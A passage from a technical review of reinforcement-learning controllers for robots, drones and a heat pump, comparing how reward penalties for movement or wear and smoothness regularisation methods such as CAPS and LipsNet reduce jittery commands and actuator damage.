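TD3 was rougher than SAC on all five tasks, though on Ant the difference was well within the spread between training runs. Ko, Goo and Hong (2026), in *DAMPER*, found the same ranking on the same tasks, but they built on Lee and colleagues' code, so their result is not fully independent.

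Neither PPO nor SAC is consistently smoother. On Hopper, PPO was twice as rough as SAC in one study, but SAC was 30% rougher than PPO in another from the same university. In the second study, the two algorithms earned almost identical returns (2,658 and 2,656 points), so PPO was not smoother simply because it had learned less. Ahn and colleagues used settings already tuned for each task, and differences in tuning may be enough to change which algorithm is smoother.

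On Ant, SAC was rougher in both studies but also scored much higher, with 3,656 points against 1,411 in Ahn and colleagues' tests. Some of its extra movement may have come from walking better.

In a heat-pump simulation, by contrast, SAC never restarted the compressor, while PPO, trained on the same reward, restarted it up to 4.3 times a day. Ahmed and colleagues, who ran the simulation, credit SAC's entropy bonus with keeping commands away from the extremes. Results from He and colleagues make this plausible, since SAC calculates its bonus on the command after the limits apply, and many versions of PPO do not. But the Brax software package includes a version of PPO that does. Versions of PPO can therefore differ in the feature that might explain the result, so choosing an algorithm by name alone is not a reliable way to protect a compressor.

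### Testing whether the reward needs the roughness

The earlier comparison of ordinary and smoother robot-arm policies can be applied to other tasks. An engineer can train or design a smoother controller for the same task, then score both controllers with the original reward, leaving out any smoothing penalty used in training. If the smoother controller earns at least as much, the roughness was not needed to reach the original controller's return.

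Ahn and colleagues' results on Pendulum clearly show oscillation that the reward did not call for. Ordinary SAC had a return of −149.3 and a smoothness score of 0.98, where lower is smoother. With their smoothing method, CATS, the return was −149.0 and the score was 0.29. By this measure, CATS removed about 70% of the roughness without reducing the return.

The comparison has to include the return. In one of Ko and colleagues' experiments on Hopper, a cruder way of applying their smoothing term cut the score from 0.24 to 0.05, but the return fell from 3,078 to 317 because the robot had become smooth by failing at the task. Judging small differences also requires enough trials. Shamass's smoother driving policy cut steering jitter by a factor of at least 14 in one simulator, but its reward was 6.3% lower, a loss that was borderline significant over 150 pairs of trials. In a second simulator,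 jitter fell by a factor of at least 8, with no significant difference in reward.

A drop in return after smoothing is weak evidence that a task needs rough commands, because the particular smoothing method may be the cause. On the same Pendulum task, CAPS, the older method of Mysore and colleagues, lowered SAC's return to −177, while CATS gave smoother commands without the loss.

The humanoid in *Athena-WBC* is a harder case. Removing the smoothness penalties from its reward improved its tracking, but its commands had more high-frequency content than the baseline's in 4,309 of 4,319 test clips. At least some of this jitter was unnecessary. Of two variants that used smoothness regularisation instead, the one that tracked better still jittered less than the version with no smoothing. The rest of the jitter may have been needed for the improved tracking.

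Passing the test shows only that the reward did not require roughness at the return the policy achieved, which may be far from the best possible. In the one-metre move described earlier, a policy that jitters and takes 3 seconds would be slower than the smooth command, which takes 2.45 seconds, but the fastest move, at 2 seconds, is still bang-bang. Better training would first make such a policy smoother and then, as it approached the optimum, return it to extreme commands.

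## Rewards that charge for movement or for wear

A designer can discourage needless movement by penalizing it in the reward. A movement penalty is based on the change between one command and the next. A wear term is based on the damage the movement probably does, and might subtract an amount from the reward for each compressor start.

The penalty has to depend on the command, because a rapid tremor may barely show in the plant's state. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) demonstrates this for a reward that favours lowering the energy stored in the state. If the command alternates at every step, the energy changes in proportion to the square of the step's duration, so at high command rates the reward includes almost no penalty for the alternation. The paper therefore adds a penalty on the size of the command. Without it, performance fell by 17% on one simulated walking robot and 21%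 on another. However, this penalty does not directly limit how much the command changes between steps, as the one-metre move showed.

### Formulas for a movement penalty

Let $\Delta a_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$ be the latest change of command. The usual penalties are

$$\lambda\,|\Delta a_t|, \qquad \lambda\,(\Delta a_t)^2, \qquad \lambda\,(a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2})^2$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets the price. The last formula uses the second difference, which is the change in the change. A command that rises at a constant rate has a second difference of zero.

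The penalties differ in how they treat one large move and several small ones. Suppose a command moves from 0 to 1 in one step, or climbs there in ten successive steps of 0.1, or makes ten moves of 0.1 back and forth. With $\lambda = 1$, the total charges are:

| Charge per step | One move of 1 | Ten moves of 0.1, same direction | Ten moves of 0.1, back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert\Delta a\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
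| $(\Delta a)^2$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second difference, squared | 2 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| $1 - e^{-\lvert\Delta a\rvert/0.1}$ | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

A penalty on the absolute change in action adds up to the action's total variation, so it suits parts that wear with distance travelled, such as valve packing. With a squared penalty, splitting one move into ten equal steps cuts the total penalty to a tenth, although the distance is the same. Of these penalties, only one on the second difference distinguishes a steady climb from jitter with steps of the same size.

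The last row comes from *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which rewards stillness instead of penalizing movement. Each joint adds $e^{-|\Delta a|/\sigma}$ to the reward at every step, and the table shows how much of this is lost to movement when $\sigma = 0.1$. This term favours one big jump over ten small moves. The loss also levels off as jumps get larger, so a policy that already jumps by ten times $\sigma$ gains almost nothing by halving its jumps.

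### The previous command

To see what a penalty does to a policy, consider a single step. The command that best serves the task is $a^*$, the previous command was $a_{\text{prev}}$, and missing $a^*$ costs $(a - a^*)^2$. Ignoring later steps, the policy should minimise

$$(a-a^*)^2 + \lambda\,|a - a_{\text{prev}}| \qquad \text{or} \qquad (a-a^*)^2 + \lambda\,(a - a_{\text{prev}})^2$$

With the absolute penalty, the best response is to leave the command alone if it is already within $\lambda/2$ of $a^*$, and otherwise to move it until it is $\lambda/2$ away. With the squared penalty, the best response is always to move the command a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the distance to $a^*$.

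The squared penalty suppresses large jumps well but barely penalises small tremors. Suppose sensor noise makes $a^*$ alternate between 0.49 and 0.51, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Under the absolute penalty, a command of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Under the squared penalty, the command moves 91% of the way towards $a^*$ at each step and settles into jitter about 83% as large as that of $a^*$. Halving the jitter would require $\lambda = 0.5$.

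Both solutions depend on $a_{\text{prev}}$, so a policy that does not observe its previous command cannot compute them. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on at 20 °C and off at 22 °C, and leaves it as it is in between. A policy that observes only the temperature must send the same command every time the room is at 21 °C, whether the heating is on or off. It can have only one switching point, so it switches every time the temperature crosses that point. With a penalty on second differences, the policy must observe its last two commands.

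Seyde and colleagues added the previous command to the state when they penalized changes in the command. Ahmed and colleagues, who penalized compressor starts, gave their policies the compressor's previous on/off state and how long it had been in that state. Neuroflight's policy lacked this information. A penalty can still help without it, because the plant's state often reveals roughly what the last command was. Xie and colleagues list only the reference motion and the body's position and speed as inputs to their humanoid policies, but a heavy movement penalty still made those policies much smoother.

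### A price is not a limit

A movement penalty sets how much task reward a change of command must add to be worthwhile, but it doesn't limit the number of changes. If the penalty is 1 point per valve movement and a disturbance makes each movement add 2 points of task reward, the policy should keep moving the valve for as long as the disturbance lasts. Doubling every task reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so a penalty weight of 0.1 can't be interpreted without knowing the rest of the reward.

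*AnyPos* (2025), a study of two-armed robots, gives its main reaching reward a weight of 200 and its squared movement penalty a weight of 0.0001. A gain of half a millionth in the reaching reward therefore pays for a full unit of squared change. (As printed, both the penalty and its weight have a minus sign, which would reward movement. This is presumably a slip in the notation.)

Designers usually find such weights by trial. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a review of 79 studies of building control that found 68 reward structures with weights set this way. Their own experiments penalized discomfort in a simulated house rather than movement or wear, but they show how uneven a weight's effect can be. Of the twelve weights they tried between 0.02 and 2, energy use responded mainly to those between about 0.05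 and 0.4. Across the whole range, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold.

They also tested a way to turn a price into something closer to a limit. The designer chooses a permitted amount $d$, and training adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J} - d),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

Here $\hat{J}$ is the estimated total violation, $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty weight changes, and the clip keeps the weight between zero and a maximum. The weight rises while violations exceed $d$. The controllers with this kind of target kept the house more comfortable than those with the largest fixed weight, but used more energy. The same rule could limit compressor starts if $d$ were set to the number the designer will accept. It would hold the average near $d$ but could still allow too many starts on some days, so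 it cannot replace a minimum run time built into the equipment.

### Experiments with movement penalties

Seyde and colleagues penalized both the size of commands and the changes between them on a simulated walker and a four-legged robot. The penalties made bang-bang behaviour less common and helped the gaits withstand disturbances slightly better, but the four-legged robot scored lower on the original reward.

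In *Athena-WBC*, adding smoothness penalties to the reward reduced the measure of change between the humanoid's commands by nearly two thirds, from 1.46 to 0.54. The penalties also made tracking worse, as mentioned earlier.

Penalties can also prevent a policy from learning at all. Seyde and colleagues showed this by training three kinds of policy to swing up a pole, walk and run. The first could choose any command in the range, the second only the two extremes, and the third the two extremes or zero. All three learned about equally well from ordinary rewards. The researchers then penalized the command and made the rewards sparse, so that a policy received them only when it was close to succeeding. The first and third kinds ended with returns of zero. They had not yet come across the task reward, so they could improve only by reducing their commands.

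The policy restricted to extremes still solved these tasks. Every command it could send incurred the full penalty, so it could not reduce the penalty by doing less, and it kept exploring.

A penalty on changes in the commands can have the same effect, because exploration requires such changes. If training adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every command, the noise alone produces an expected squared change of $2\sigma^2$ per actuator. Xie and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.1$ on a humanoid with 28 joints, which gives 0.56 per step. The maximum reward for imitating the reference motion was 1 per step, so at a penalty weight of 1, the noise offset more than half of that reward, however smooth the underlying policy was.

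They trained the humanoid with three weights on the squared change. The table gives the share of the command signal's energy above 10 hertz, averaged over three training runs.

| Penalty weight | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| 0.01 | 9.2% | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | Not learned | 0.5% |

The heaviest penalty gave the smoothest walking and footwork, but the humanoid never learned the backflip. The penalty on noise may explain this. Early in training, a clumsy backflip probably earned less than 0.56 per step for imitation, so each further step lowered the total reward. Because training ended an attempt when it went badly wrong, failing quickly scored better than continuing. A reward for stillness, like the one for the lunar robot, avoids this problem because it is never negative.

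There is little evidence that a movement penalty can increase oscillation. At a weight of 0.01, walking was marginally rougher than with no penalty, but the difference is small enough to be chance over three runs. A penalty could in principle increase oscillation because it slows the policy's corrections, and late corrections can make an unstable plant sway. That sway would be slow, however, and the experiment showed no sign of it.

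A moderate penalty sometimes improves performance on the task. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) tested increasingly strong penalties on incoherent sequences of commands, using a simulated robot arm that assembled furniture. As the penalty increased, the arm's motion became steadily smoother, but its success rate rose and then fell. The paper suggests that a strong penalty kept the arm from making necessary corrections.

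Designers have also tried to make training less sensitive to the penalty weight. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a large smoothness penalty stopped its flying robot from learning, and that even a weight of 0.02 made training unstable later. When the penalty applied only past a threshold, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gave similar task rewards and smoothness. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) uses a two-stage curriculum to separate the task reward from the penalties. Introducing the penalties after the policy has found the task reward should prevent the failure that Seyde and colleagues saw with sparse rewards.

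### A price on each compressor start

None of these penalties counts compressor starts. A variable-speed compressor that drops from 5% power to zero makes a small change of command, but it will need a restart. Ahmed and colleagues therefore charged for the start itself. They assumed that a replacement compressor costs about €2,000 and that the original is rated for about 150,000 starts:

$$c = \frac{€2{,}000}{150{,}000} \approx €0.0133 \text{ per start}$$

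Because the policy pays a share of the replacement cost at every start, discounting no longer hides that cost. The complete reward was

$$r_t = -\big(J_t^{\text{discomfort}} + J_t^{\text{electricity}} + J_t^{\text{wear}}\big)$$

with discomfort in kelvin-hours and the other two terms in euros. One kelvin-hour means one degree outside the comfort band for an hour, so the reward valued it at €1. A surcharge applied to starts less than an hour apart.

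The house is from BOPTEST, a collection of simulated buildings that the building-simulation association IBPSA publishes for comparing controllers. IBPSA's *Test Cases* describes it as a home for a family of five in Brussels, with floor heating and a variable-power 15-kilowatt heat pump. Ahmed and colleagues trained SAC and PPO policies for 5 million steps each on a fast approximate model of the house, then tested them in BOPTEST over two 14-day periods, one around the coldest part of the year and one with typical heating demand. The baseline is the controller supplied with the test case.

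| Period and controller | Starts per day | Discomfort (K·h) | Electricity cost (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, baseline | 1.07 | 8.4 | 0.909 |
| Cold, SAC | 0 | 0.8 | 1.013 |
| Cold, PPO | 4.29 | 6.9 | 0.631 |
| Typical, baseline | 1.50 | 9.4 | 0.413 |
| Typical, SAC | 0 | 6.3 | 0.631 |
| Typical, PPO | 2.64 | 9.1 | 0.255 |

SAC's steady running also kept the house more comfortable than the baseline did. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise that this raised the cost by only 11.5% in the cold period, but by their figures the cost rose by 53% in the typical period. PPO restarted the compressor more often than the baseline in both periods, but it cost less and kept the house slightly more comfortable.

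They argue that the starts SAC avoids are worth more than its extra operating cost. In the cold period it avoided 15 starts, worth €0.20, while the cost rose by 0.10, which they read as €0.10. But IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation* defines BOPTEST's operating cost per square metre of floor. The house measures 192 square metres (12 by 16 metres), so the extra cost was about €20, roughly a hundred times the value of the starts avoided. In the typical period, SAC spent an extra €42 and avoided starts worth €0.28.

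The energy figures confirm the units. The study's results table gives the baseline 3.478 kilowatt-hours for the cold fortnight. According to Liebeskind and colleagues, who used the same house, the heat pump's fan and circulation pump together draw 531 watts whenever the compressor runs, so they alone would use that much in under seven hours. Multiplying the figure by 192 gives a plausible 668 kilowatt-hours. Dividing cost by energy gives an electricity price of €0.26 per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the median of €0.24 that *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) gives for this test case's most variable tariff.

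SAC's extra spending also improved comfort, so it would be unfair to count all of it as the cost of fewer starts. The household paid about €2.60 for each kelvin-hour of discomfort avoided in the cold period, a price many people might accept, and about €13 in the typical period. Fewer starts did not repay the extra cost in either period.

The price of a start, €0.0133, was probably too low to affect the policy. Keeping the fan and pump running costs about €0.13 an hour, so switching them off for more than about six minutes saves more than a restart costs. The policy sent a command only every 15 minutes, so switching off for even one step was cheaper than idling, leaving aside the surcharge and the losses during start-up.

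If the training reward counted the electricity of the whole house, as its formula suggests, the total penalties in the cold period were about 183 for the baseline, 195 for SAC and 129 for PPO. In the typical period they were 89, 128 and 58. PPO therefore did best by the reward, even with the penalty for its extra starts. On this reading, the penalty failed to discourage cycling, and SAC spared the compressor only because it optimised the reward poorly. If the reward instead used cost per square metre, SAC did best, but the reward then valued electricity at less than a hundredth of its real price relative to starts.

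At PPO's 4.29 starts a day, the compressor would take about 96 years to reach its rated 150,000 starts. At the baseline's 1.50, it would take 274 years. Commands every 15 minutes allow at most 48 starts a day, and only near that rate would the compressor reach its rating within its ordinary life, in a little under 9 years. Yet Ahmed and colleagues call cycling the main cause of compressor wear in home heat pumps. If they are right, either real compressors must tolerate far fewer starts than the rating suggests, or short runs must do damage that a count of starts doesn't measure.

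SAC's record of zero starts depends on the study counting the compressor as running whenever the command exceeded 0.1% of capacity. SAC's lowest commands were 0.7% in the cold period and about 0.1% in the typical one. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that real variable-speed compressors have a minimum of 10% to 20%. In the typical period, SAC's commands averaged 9.8% and some reached 85%, so many must have been below 10%. At those times, a real machine would have had to switch off or deliver more heat than the policy commanded.

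The heat pump counted as on under the baseline's stricter test only while it drew more than 50 watts. If the compressor draws about 5 kilowatts at full power, SAC's lowest commands correspond to roughly 5 and 35 watts, which would have counted as off under that test.

The study has no policy trained without the wear term, so it cannot show that the term prevented any starts. It also mentions only one training run per algorithm. The two policies differed greatly under the same reward, which suggests that something other than the price determined how often the compressor started. Ahmed and colleagues plan to vary the price in future work. That test would need prices of around €1 or more per start, because each of PPO's extra starts in the cold period saved about €1.20.

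### Rewards for remaining life

A fixed penalty per start treats every start as equally damaging. *Prolonging Tool Life* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated damage from the forces that a task put on a tool, and tested the result by using real plastic tools until they broke. A robot arm used the tools to push a 2-kilogram object or open a door.

After each simulated attempt, a stress analysis divided the tool into small elements and calculated the stress in each one over time. Rainflow counting turned the stresses into cycles, and Miner's rule, described earlier, added up the damage $D_i$ to element $i$. The remaining life is that of the weakest element:

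$$\eta^* = \min_i\left(\frac{1}{D_i} - 1\right)$$

If one attempt uses a thousandth of the weakest element's life, the tool can survive 999 more attempts. The policy received its ordinary task reward at every step, plus a reward at the end that rose with $\eta^*$. Training credited part of this final reward to earlier steps, because an awkward grip at the start can cause damage later.

The final reward applied only if the robot completed the task, because otherwise a policy could have earned it by never touching the object. In their main method, Wu and colleagues rescaled the reward to the range of lifetimes in recent successful attempts. Tool life improved much less when they tried the fixed formula $1 - 1/\eta^*$, under which extending a tool's life from 100 uses to 1,000 raises the reward only from 0.99 to 0.999.

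When pushing the object in simulation, the tools lasted 1.3 to 8 times as long as they did with the task reward alone. The researchers then 3D-printed two of the tools, notched them so they would break sooner, and ran each policy on a real arm. The table gives the number of uses before breaking, averaged over three trials.

| Task and tool | Task reward only | With the remaining-life reward |
|---|---|---|
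| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | Over 900 |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | Over 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

The researchers stopped two of the tests before the tool broke. These tests are much stronger evidence than a lower smoothness score because they count actual failures. The tools mostly broke where the stress analysis had predicted, but the size of the gain was harder to predict. For tool 2 on the door, the simulation gave a 6.5-fold improvement, but the real tool lasted only 1.6 times as long. The notches may account for some of this difference.

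Much of the gain came from pressing with a sturdier part of the tool, which has little to do with jitter. The method could also work for a gear or a valve stem if engineers had a comparable stress model, but the experiment did not test an actuator.

The idea of rewarding remaining life is older. Jha and colleagues, in the simulation of a wearing motor shaft described earlier, forecast at each step when the shaft would fail if the present command continued. The reward was

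$$r = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(0.1\,i^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 10\,u^2 + 100\,(L^* - L)^2\Big)$$

where $i$ is the motor's current, $\omega$ its speed, $u$ its voltage, $L$ the forecast remaining life and $L^*$ the desired remaining life. The policy was a table with 125,000 states and 20 possible voltages, and learning settled after about 1,500 simulated runs.

The last term penalizes a life that is too long as well as one that is too short. Without the penalty on a long life, the reward would favour a motor that stands still and never wears out, because the reward doesn't include a task for the motor and all the other terms favour standing still. The experiment shows that a policy can use up a part's life at a chosen rate, but it doesn't test how much less useful work a motor must do to last longer. It also assumes that the wear rate is known exactly.

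### Errors in the wear model

A wear model has to connect a quantity the controller can measure or simulate, such as compressor starts or valve stem position, to damage in a particular part. The engineer then needs a damage rate from tests on similar equipment, and a price for that damage in the same units as the rest of the reward. As the heat-pump study shows, two figures in euros are still in different units if one is per house and the other is per square metre.

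The damage rate may also change as the part ages. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) estimates how much strength each joint of a simulated robot has left from the robot's last ten observations and commands. The policy uses this estimate to rely more on the healthy joints, but it is not designed to prevent wear. A wear term could use a similar estimate to increase the penalty for moving a joint that is already weak, although lost strength is only one sign of wear.

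Training can raise the reward through commands that reduce the estimated damage without reducing the real damage. For example, the reward counts a compressor as running when its command is above 0.1%, so a policy can avoid every start penalty by holding the command at 0.2%, which a real compressor would probably treat as off. SAC's lowest commands were close to 0.2%, though the study doesn't show that the threshold caused them.

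A simpler proxy for damage can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues trained another policy to minimise the torque at the end of the robot's arm, assuming that gentler handling would reduce damage to the tool. This helped with three of the four tools but did poorly with tool 2, because the policy pushed with a part of the tool that needed little torque but concentrated the stress in a weak spot. Readings from a force sensor on the arm would have improved despite this stress.

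Wear can also shift to parts where the reward doesn't penalize it. Here the reward penalized the electricity used by the fan and circulation pump, but not their wear. In the cold period, both would have had to run for the whole fortnight under SAC, and its average change of command was more than twice the baseline's.

An engineer can catch some of these errors by checking the trained policy with a measure that was not in the reward. For the heat pump, the engineer could recount the starts from the recorded commands, treating any command below 10% as off, and add up the running hours of the fan and pump.

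## Training the policy to respond smoothly

A designer can also change the training loss rather than the reward. Training reduces this loss by adjusting the network's weights. Smoothness regularisation adds a term to the loss that grows when the policy responds abruptly.

### Why a loss term needs no trial and error

The simulator returns the movement penalty in the reward as a number, with no formula linking it to the network's weights. The policy therefore has to try smoother commands by chance, and the algorithm then has to pick out the small gain from all the other rewards. Xie and colleagues add that designers usually keep the penalty small to protect the task reward, which makes the gain even harder to detect.

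A loss term penalizes the difference between the policy's commands in two states. Both commands are differentiable functions of the weights, so the gradient of this term gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, even if the policy has never sent a smooth command.

In the tracking task described earlier, lowering a steep policy's slope $k$ from 10 to 9 doesn't change the reward, because the limits cut its commands to the same size either way. Before the limits apply, however, the network's outputs for the two errors in the cycle, 0.3 and −0.7, are 3 and −7 at a slope of 10. A loss term equal to their squared difference is

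$$(0.3k + 0.7k)^2 = k^2 = 100$$

and its derivative is $2k = 20$. Training can therefore start reducing the slope at once, although the reward gives it no reason to. If the term compares commands after a tanh, the derivative is much smaller, because the tanh is nearly flat at these values.

Unlike a movement penalty in the reward, a loss term also avoids penalizing exploration noise. Ahn and colleagues compute their term from the mean of the policy's Gaussian action distribution, so the noise doesn't directly add to it. They also cite earlier work in which movement penalties in the reward increased oscillation when task rewards were sparse.

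The method treats the recorded states as fixed, so it doesn't account for how a different command would have changed the states that followed. It also doesn't let the policy observe its previous command, which can be necessary, as in the thermostat example.

### CAPS and the drone

The usual starting point is CAPS, short for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2020. If $J_\pi$ is the objective that the algorithm ordinarily maximises, CAPS maximises

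$$J_\pi - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\|$$

The term with weight $\lambda_T$ promotes temporal smoothness by comparing the commands for two successive states. The term with weight $\lambda_S$ promotes spatial smoothness by comparing the command for the current state with the command for an artificial neighbour $\bar s_t$. The algorithm makes this neighbour by adding random noise to the current state, and the designer sets the noise size $\sigma$ to match the expected sensor error.

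CAPS lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) in all 16 combinations of four simulated tasks and four algorithms, by between 6% (SAC on the landing task) and 87% (TD3 on the pendulum). With three of the four algorithms, the pendulum policies earned somewhat less return because they reached the target more slowly. On the four-legged Ant, PPO's score fell by 74% and its return rose from 3,735 to 4,257.

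The most important test was on the drone whose motors had overheated under Neuroflight. Mysore and colleagues kept Neuroflight's algorithm and network but reduced its elaborate reward to tracking error and a term for keeping enough throttle to stay airborne. All ten policies they trained with CAPS could fly, and training took a tenth of the data Neuroflight had needed.

| Controller | Tracking error (deg/s) | Current (A) | Smoothness score (×1,000) |
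|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.30 |
| PPO, temporal term only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.10 |
| PPO, spatial term only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| PPO, both terms (CAPS) | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by 79% compared with Neuroflight. Mysore and colleagues describe this as almost 80% less power, which is right if the battery voltage stayed about the same. If the current in the motor windings fell in proportion, the windings produced about a twentieth as much heat.

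But Neuroflight is a weak baseline on this measure. Compared with the PID controller, CAPS drew 40% less current but had nearly twice the tracking error, so some of the reduction may have come from following the pilot less closely. The experiment also changed both the reward and the loss, so it doesn't show that CAPS caused the whole improvement. The redesigned reward described earlier also lowered the current, to 5.9 amperes.

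### Choosing which commands to compare

CAPS adds the same amount of noise to every state, so it asks for about the same flatness everywhere. Mathematicians describe flatness with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|\pi(s_1) - \pi(s_2)\| \le K\,\|s_1 - s_2\|$$

holds for every pair of states. A policy with a small constant cannot respond sharply anywhere, even where the task requires it.

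In *L2C2* (2022), Taisuke Kobayashi made the limit local. L2C2 picks each neighbour at random from a box around the current state, and the box is wider for quantities that changed more in the last step. If one joint turned by 0.2 radians and another by 0.001, the neighbour can differ by up to 0.2 in the first angle but only 0.001 in the second. L2C2 did well in four noisy simulations, but in later tests by Ahn and colleagues, policies trained with it had a higher, meaning worse, smoothness score than policies with no smoothing in six of ten cases.

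Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, trace this to three faults in the original implementation and correct each of them:

- L2C2 gave less weight to distant neighbours and measured distance by the quantity that differed most. With 27 quantities, the largest of 27 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 0.96, so almost every neighbour counted as distant and got about a hundredth of the maximum weight. The new version rescales the distance.
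- L2C2 measured the difference between two command distributions on a scale that ends at 1. Near the end of the scale the derivative vanishes, so the most abrupt responses received hardly any correction. The new measure has no upper limit.
- L2C2 averaged the penalty over all recorded states. The new version gives more weight to the worst ones.

With all three corrections, the method smoothed the commands on three simulated tasks with two algorithms, and it improved the return in five of the six cases. Kobayashi and Yamanaka then tested it on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, using a reward that already included smoothing terms. Over ten trials, the robot followed its speed commands about as accurately as before, with lower joint speeds and torques and less mechanical work. Its body also accelerated less vertically, which suggests softer landings. When they doubled the sideways speed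 and removed the pauses between commands, the robot fell under the ordinary policy but stayed up under the smoothed one. They did not measure wear, but torque and landing impacts are closer to the causes of wear than a smoothness score is.

Another way to find neighbours is to use states that the plant could really have reached. Kwak and Hwang's ASAP treats states as neighbours if they could all follow the same previous state, given the randomness in the commands and the plant. A second output of the network learns to predict, from the previous state, the average command that the policy will give next, and the loss penalizes the policy for departing from that prediction. Over six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43% with PPO and 28% with SAC.

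ASAP takes its temporal term from Grad-CAPS, the method introduced in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024). Grad-CAPS replaces the difference between commands with the second difference, which is zero for a steady rise. Penalising the second difference alone would still reward making every change smaller, so the method divides it by the net change over two steps. If a command rises by 15 and then falls by 10, the second difference is 25 and the net change is 5, giving a penalty of 5. The same zigzag with steps a fifth as large also gives 5. If the command instead rises by 15 and then by 10, the penalty is 5/25, or 0.2. The method also caps the divided term, because the net change can be close to zero.

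Grad-CAPS hurts performance less than CAPS on tasks that need quick changes, but it sometimes smooths the commands only slightly. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, CAPS cut the average change in commands by 39% and the return by 22%. Grad-CAPS kept the full return but cut the average change by only 10%.

On the humanoid in *Athena-WBC*, however, Grad-CAPS smoothed more strongly than CAPS. Grad-CAPS reduced high-frequency content below the baseline's in most of the 4,319 test clips, while CAPS did so in only 584. CAPS gave the best tracking. The paper limits this comparison to the weights it tested.

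### Limiting the slope of the network

CAPS estimates the size of the policy's Jacobian $J$, its matrix of slopes, by trying neighbouring states. Other methods calculate or limit it directly.

LipsNet, which Song and colleagues published in 2023, uses the network's structure to limit how sharply its output changes with its input. It divides the output by the size of the network's Jacobian and multiplies the result by a learned coefficient that training keeps small. The controller must compute a Jacobian for every command, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka consider poorly suited to robots with little computing power. LipsNet++, from 2025, moves this calculation into training and adds a filter that removes some frequencies from the observations.

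LipsNet and LipsNet++ have produced uneven results. In Kwak and Hwang's tests with SAC, LipsNet's smoothness score (lower is smoother) was 2% lower than an ordinary network's on Hopper and 11% higher on Walker. Adding ASAP to LipsNet cut the score by about half on both tasks. In Ahn and colleagues' tests with PPO, LipsNet++ lowered the score on Ant by 82% and raised the return, but on Pendulum it made the commands rougher and the return fell from −218 to −671.

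*POISE* (2026) smooths the critic instead of the policy. Adding its method to TD3 policies that already use LipsNet lowered their score by a further factor of 1.2 to 4.3. For policies that use LipsNet++, the factor was 1.1 to 13. Limiting the policy's slope had evidently left some roughness caused by the critic. The return rose on the landing task but fell on Hopper and Walker.

Spectral normalisation is a simpler way to build in a limit. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) divides each layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch its input. No layer can then stretch its input, so neither can the whole network. The limit applies in every state and direction, including those where a sharp response would be useful.

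The method known as Lipschitz-constrained policies, or LCP, instead adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\big\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a \mid s)\big\|^2$$

It measures how quickly the probability of a recorded command changes with the state. *DAMP* (2026) uses it to train a walking humanoid. For a bell curve with a fixed width $\sigma$ and centre $\mu(s)$, the penalty equals

$$\frac{\|J^{T}(a - \mu(s))\|^2}{\sigma^4}$$

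This averages to $\|J\|^2/\sigma^2$ over the random commands, so LCP penalizes the whole Jacobian on average. But each sample measures the Jacobian in only one random direction, which makes the estimate noisy. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier uses of LCP on humanoids typically applied the same limit to every direction of the state.

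Xie and colleagues remove the randomness by adding $10\,\|J\|^2$ to PPO's loss. They calculate $J$ exactly, but this makes each round of training about 1.5 times slower, and with an ordinary network, training also needed almost twice as many rounds. They therefore designed a network in which the Jacobian requires no extra calculation:

$$a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + \hat a_t$$

Here $\hat a_t$ contains the joint angles of the recorded movement that the humanoid should imitate. The network takes only this recording as input and produces the matrix $K_t$ and the vector $k_t$. The body's actual state $s_t$ enters only through multiplication by $K_t$, so the Jacobian is $K_t$.

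| Share of command energy above 10 Hz | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| LCP | 9.5% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Jacobian penalty, linear policy | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

Xie and colleagues used the same weight for every movement, while the movement penalty in the reward had to be tuned for each one. The linear policy also learned faster than the alternatives. It controlled a real four-legged Spot robot with an arm, computing joint targets 30 times a second but updating its matrix only 15 times a second.

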